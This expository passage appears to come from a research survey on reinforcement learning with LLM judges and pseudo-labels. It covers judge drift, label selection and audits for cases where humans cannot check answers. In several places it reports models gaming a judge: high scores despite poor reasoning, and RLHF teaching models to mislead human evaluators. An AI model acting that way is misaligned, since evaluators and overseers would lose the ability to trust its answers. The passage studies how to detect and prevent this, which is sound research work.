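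Retraining a judge inside the loop can also help. Chu and colleagues tested their judge after each round on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, and its accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent. Chen and Pan's self-refreshed judge recovered less each time. One likely reason is that it learned from its own labels rather than from how the loop had produced each answer, as Chu and colleagues' judge did. RM-Bench is fixed, though, so the accuracy gain doesn't show how well the judge handles answers from the current policy.

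A company could apply the same caution to a judge's instructions. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed system in which people label about 300 outputs a week. If the judge drifts, the team retunes the judge's grading criteria, reviews the new version by hand before using it, and keeps the old version so it can revert. The judge stayed within the range of human raters throughout the reported trial, so the team never had to use this procedure.

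**Adding outside data** is the best-supported way to continue training. When Wang and colleagues removed the wrong pseudo-labels, training became stable, which suggests that those labels were causing the collapse. When they corrected only a random selection of those labels, training still collapsed. The choice of questions therefore matters more for continuing training than for estimating an average.

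They measure a label's value by the distance between the advantages that GRPO computes with the pseudo-label and those it computes with the true answer. By this measure, a label is worth more when the right answer is among the sampled answers but outvoted than when it is absent. In the earlier vote of five for 75 and three for 85, the true label, 85, reverses every advantage, and the distance is 5.7. If the other three answers were 65, none would be right, so the true label would reduce all the advantages to zero, and the distance would be 2.8.

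Nobody can compute this distance without the label, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to estimate it from the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how those answers split. The first identifies pseudo-labels that are probably right, which the loop keeps. The second picks the most valuable of the remaining questions for labelling, and the loop discards the rest. With labels for 20 per cent of the questions, this method beat ordinary majority voting across several models on both mathematics and logic tasks.

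*TraPO* (2025) reports results close to fully supervised training with labels for only 10 per cent of the data. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that small models could earn high scores from a judge despite reasoning poorly, and that adding rewards for answers checked against a key generally prevented this. Occasionally the problem persisted on the unlabelled questions even when signals from the labelled ones were reasonable, so a team should also audit answers to unlabelled questions.

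### When people cannot judge the answers

All of this assumes the labels are correct. Dorner and colleagues observe that experts find it increasingly hard to evaluate new models, and on the hardest tasks human labels may be little more accurate than the judge's.

A large failure can still be detected when labels contain random errors. Suppose people misjudge 20 per cent of answers, whether right or wrong. A policy with a true accuracy of 20 per cent would appear to score 32 per cent, still far below a verdict rate of 94 per cent. Small changes become much harder to detect, because a rise from 20 to 25 per cent would look like a rise from 32 to 35. Detecting it would take about 3,900 labels per checkpoint instead of 1,090.

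More labels don't help if people and the judge make the same mistakes. Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues showing that RLHF can teach models to mislead human evaluators. If training makes wrong answers more convincing to everyone, the human labels will drift along with the judge's verdicts, and the gap between them may stay small.

People can still notice some failures that a judge rewards. Chen and Pan showed three raters pairs of images for 100 prompts, without saying which model had made them, and asked which image matched the prompt better. When the raters had a preference, they chose the original model's image 68 per cent of the time over the one from the model trained with a frozen judge, and 74 per cent of the time over the one from the model trained with a shared judge. They had no clear preference when asked which image was better rendered, so the damage was visible only when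 they were asked about the match to the prompt.

If people cannot assess the answers, a team can audit the judge on related problems with known solutions, much as Moonshot trains its grader on checkable tasks. The team would then have to assume that the judge makes similar mistakes on the problems nobody can check.
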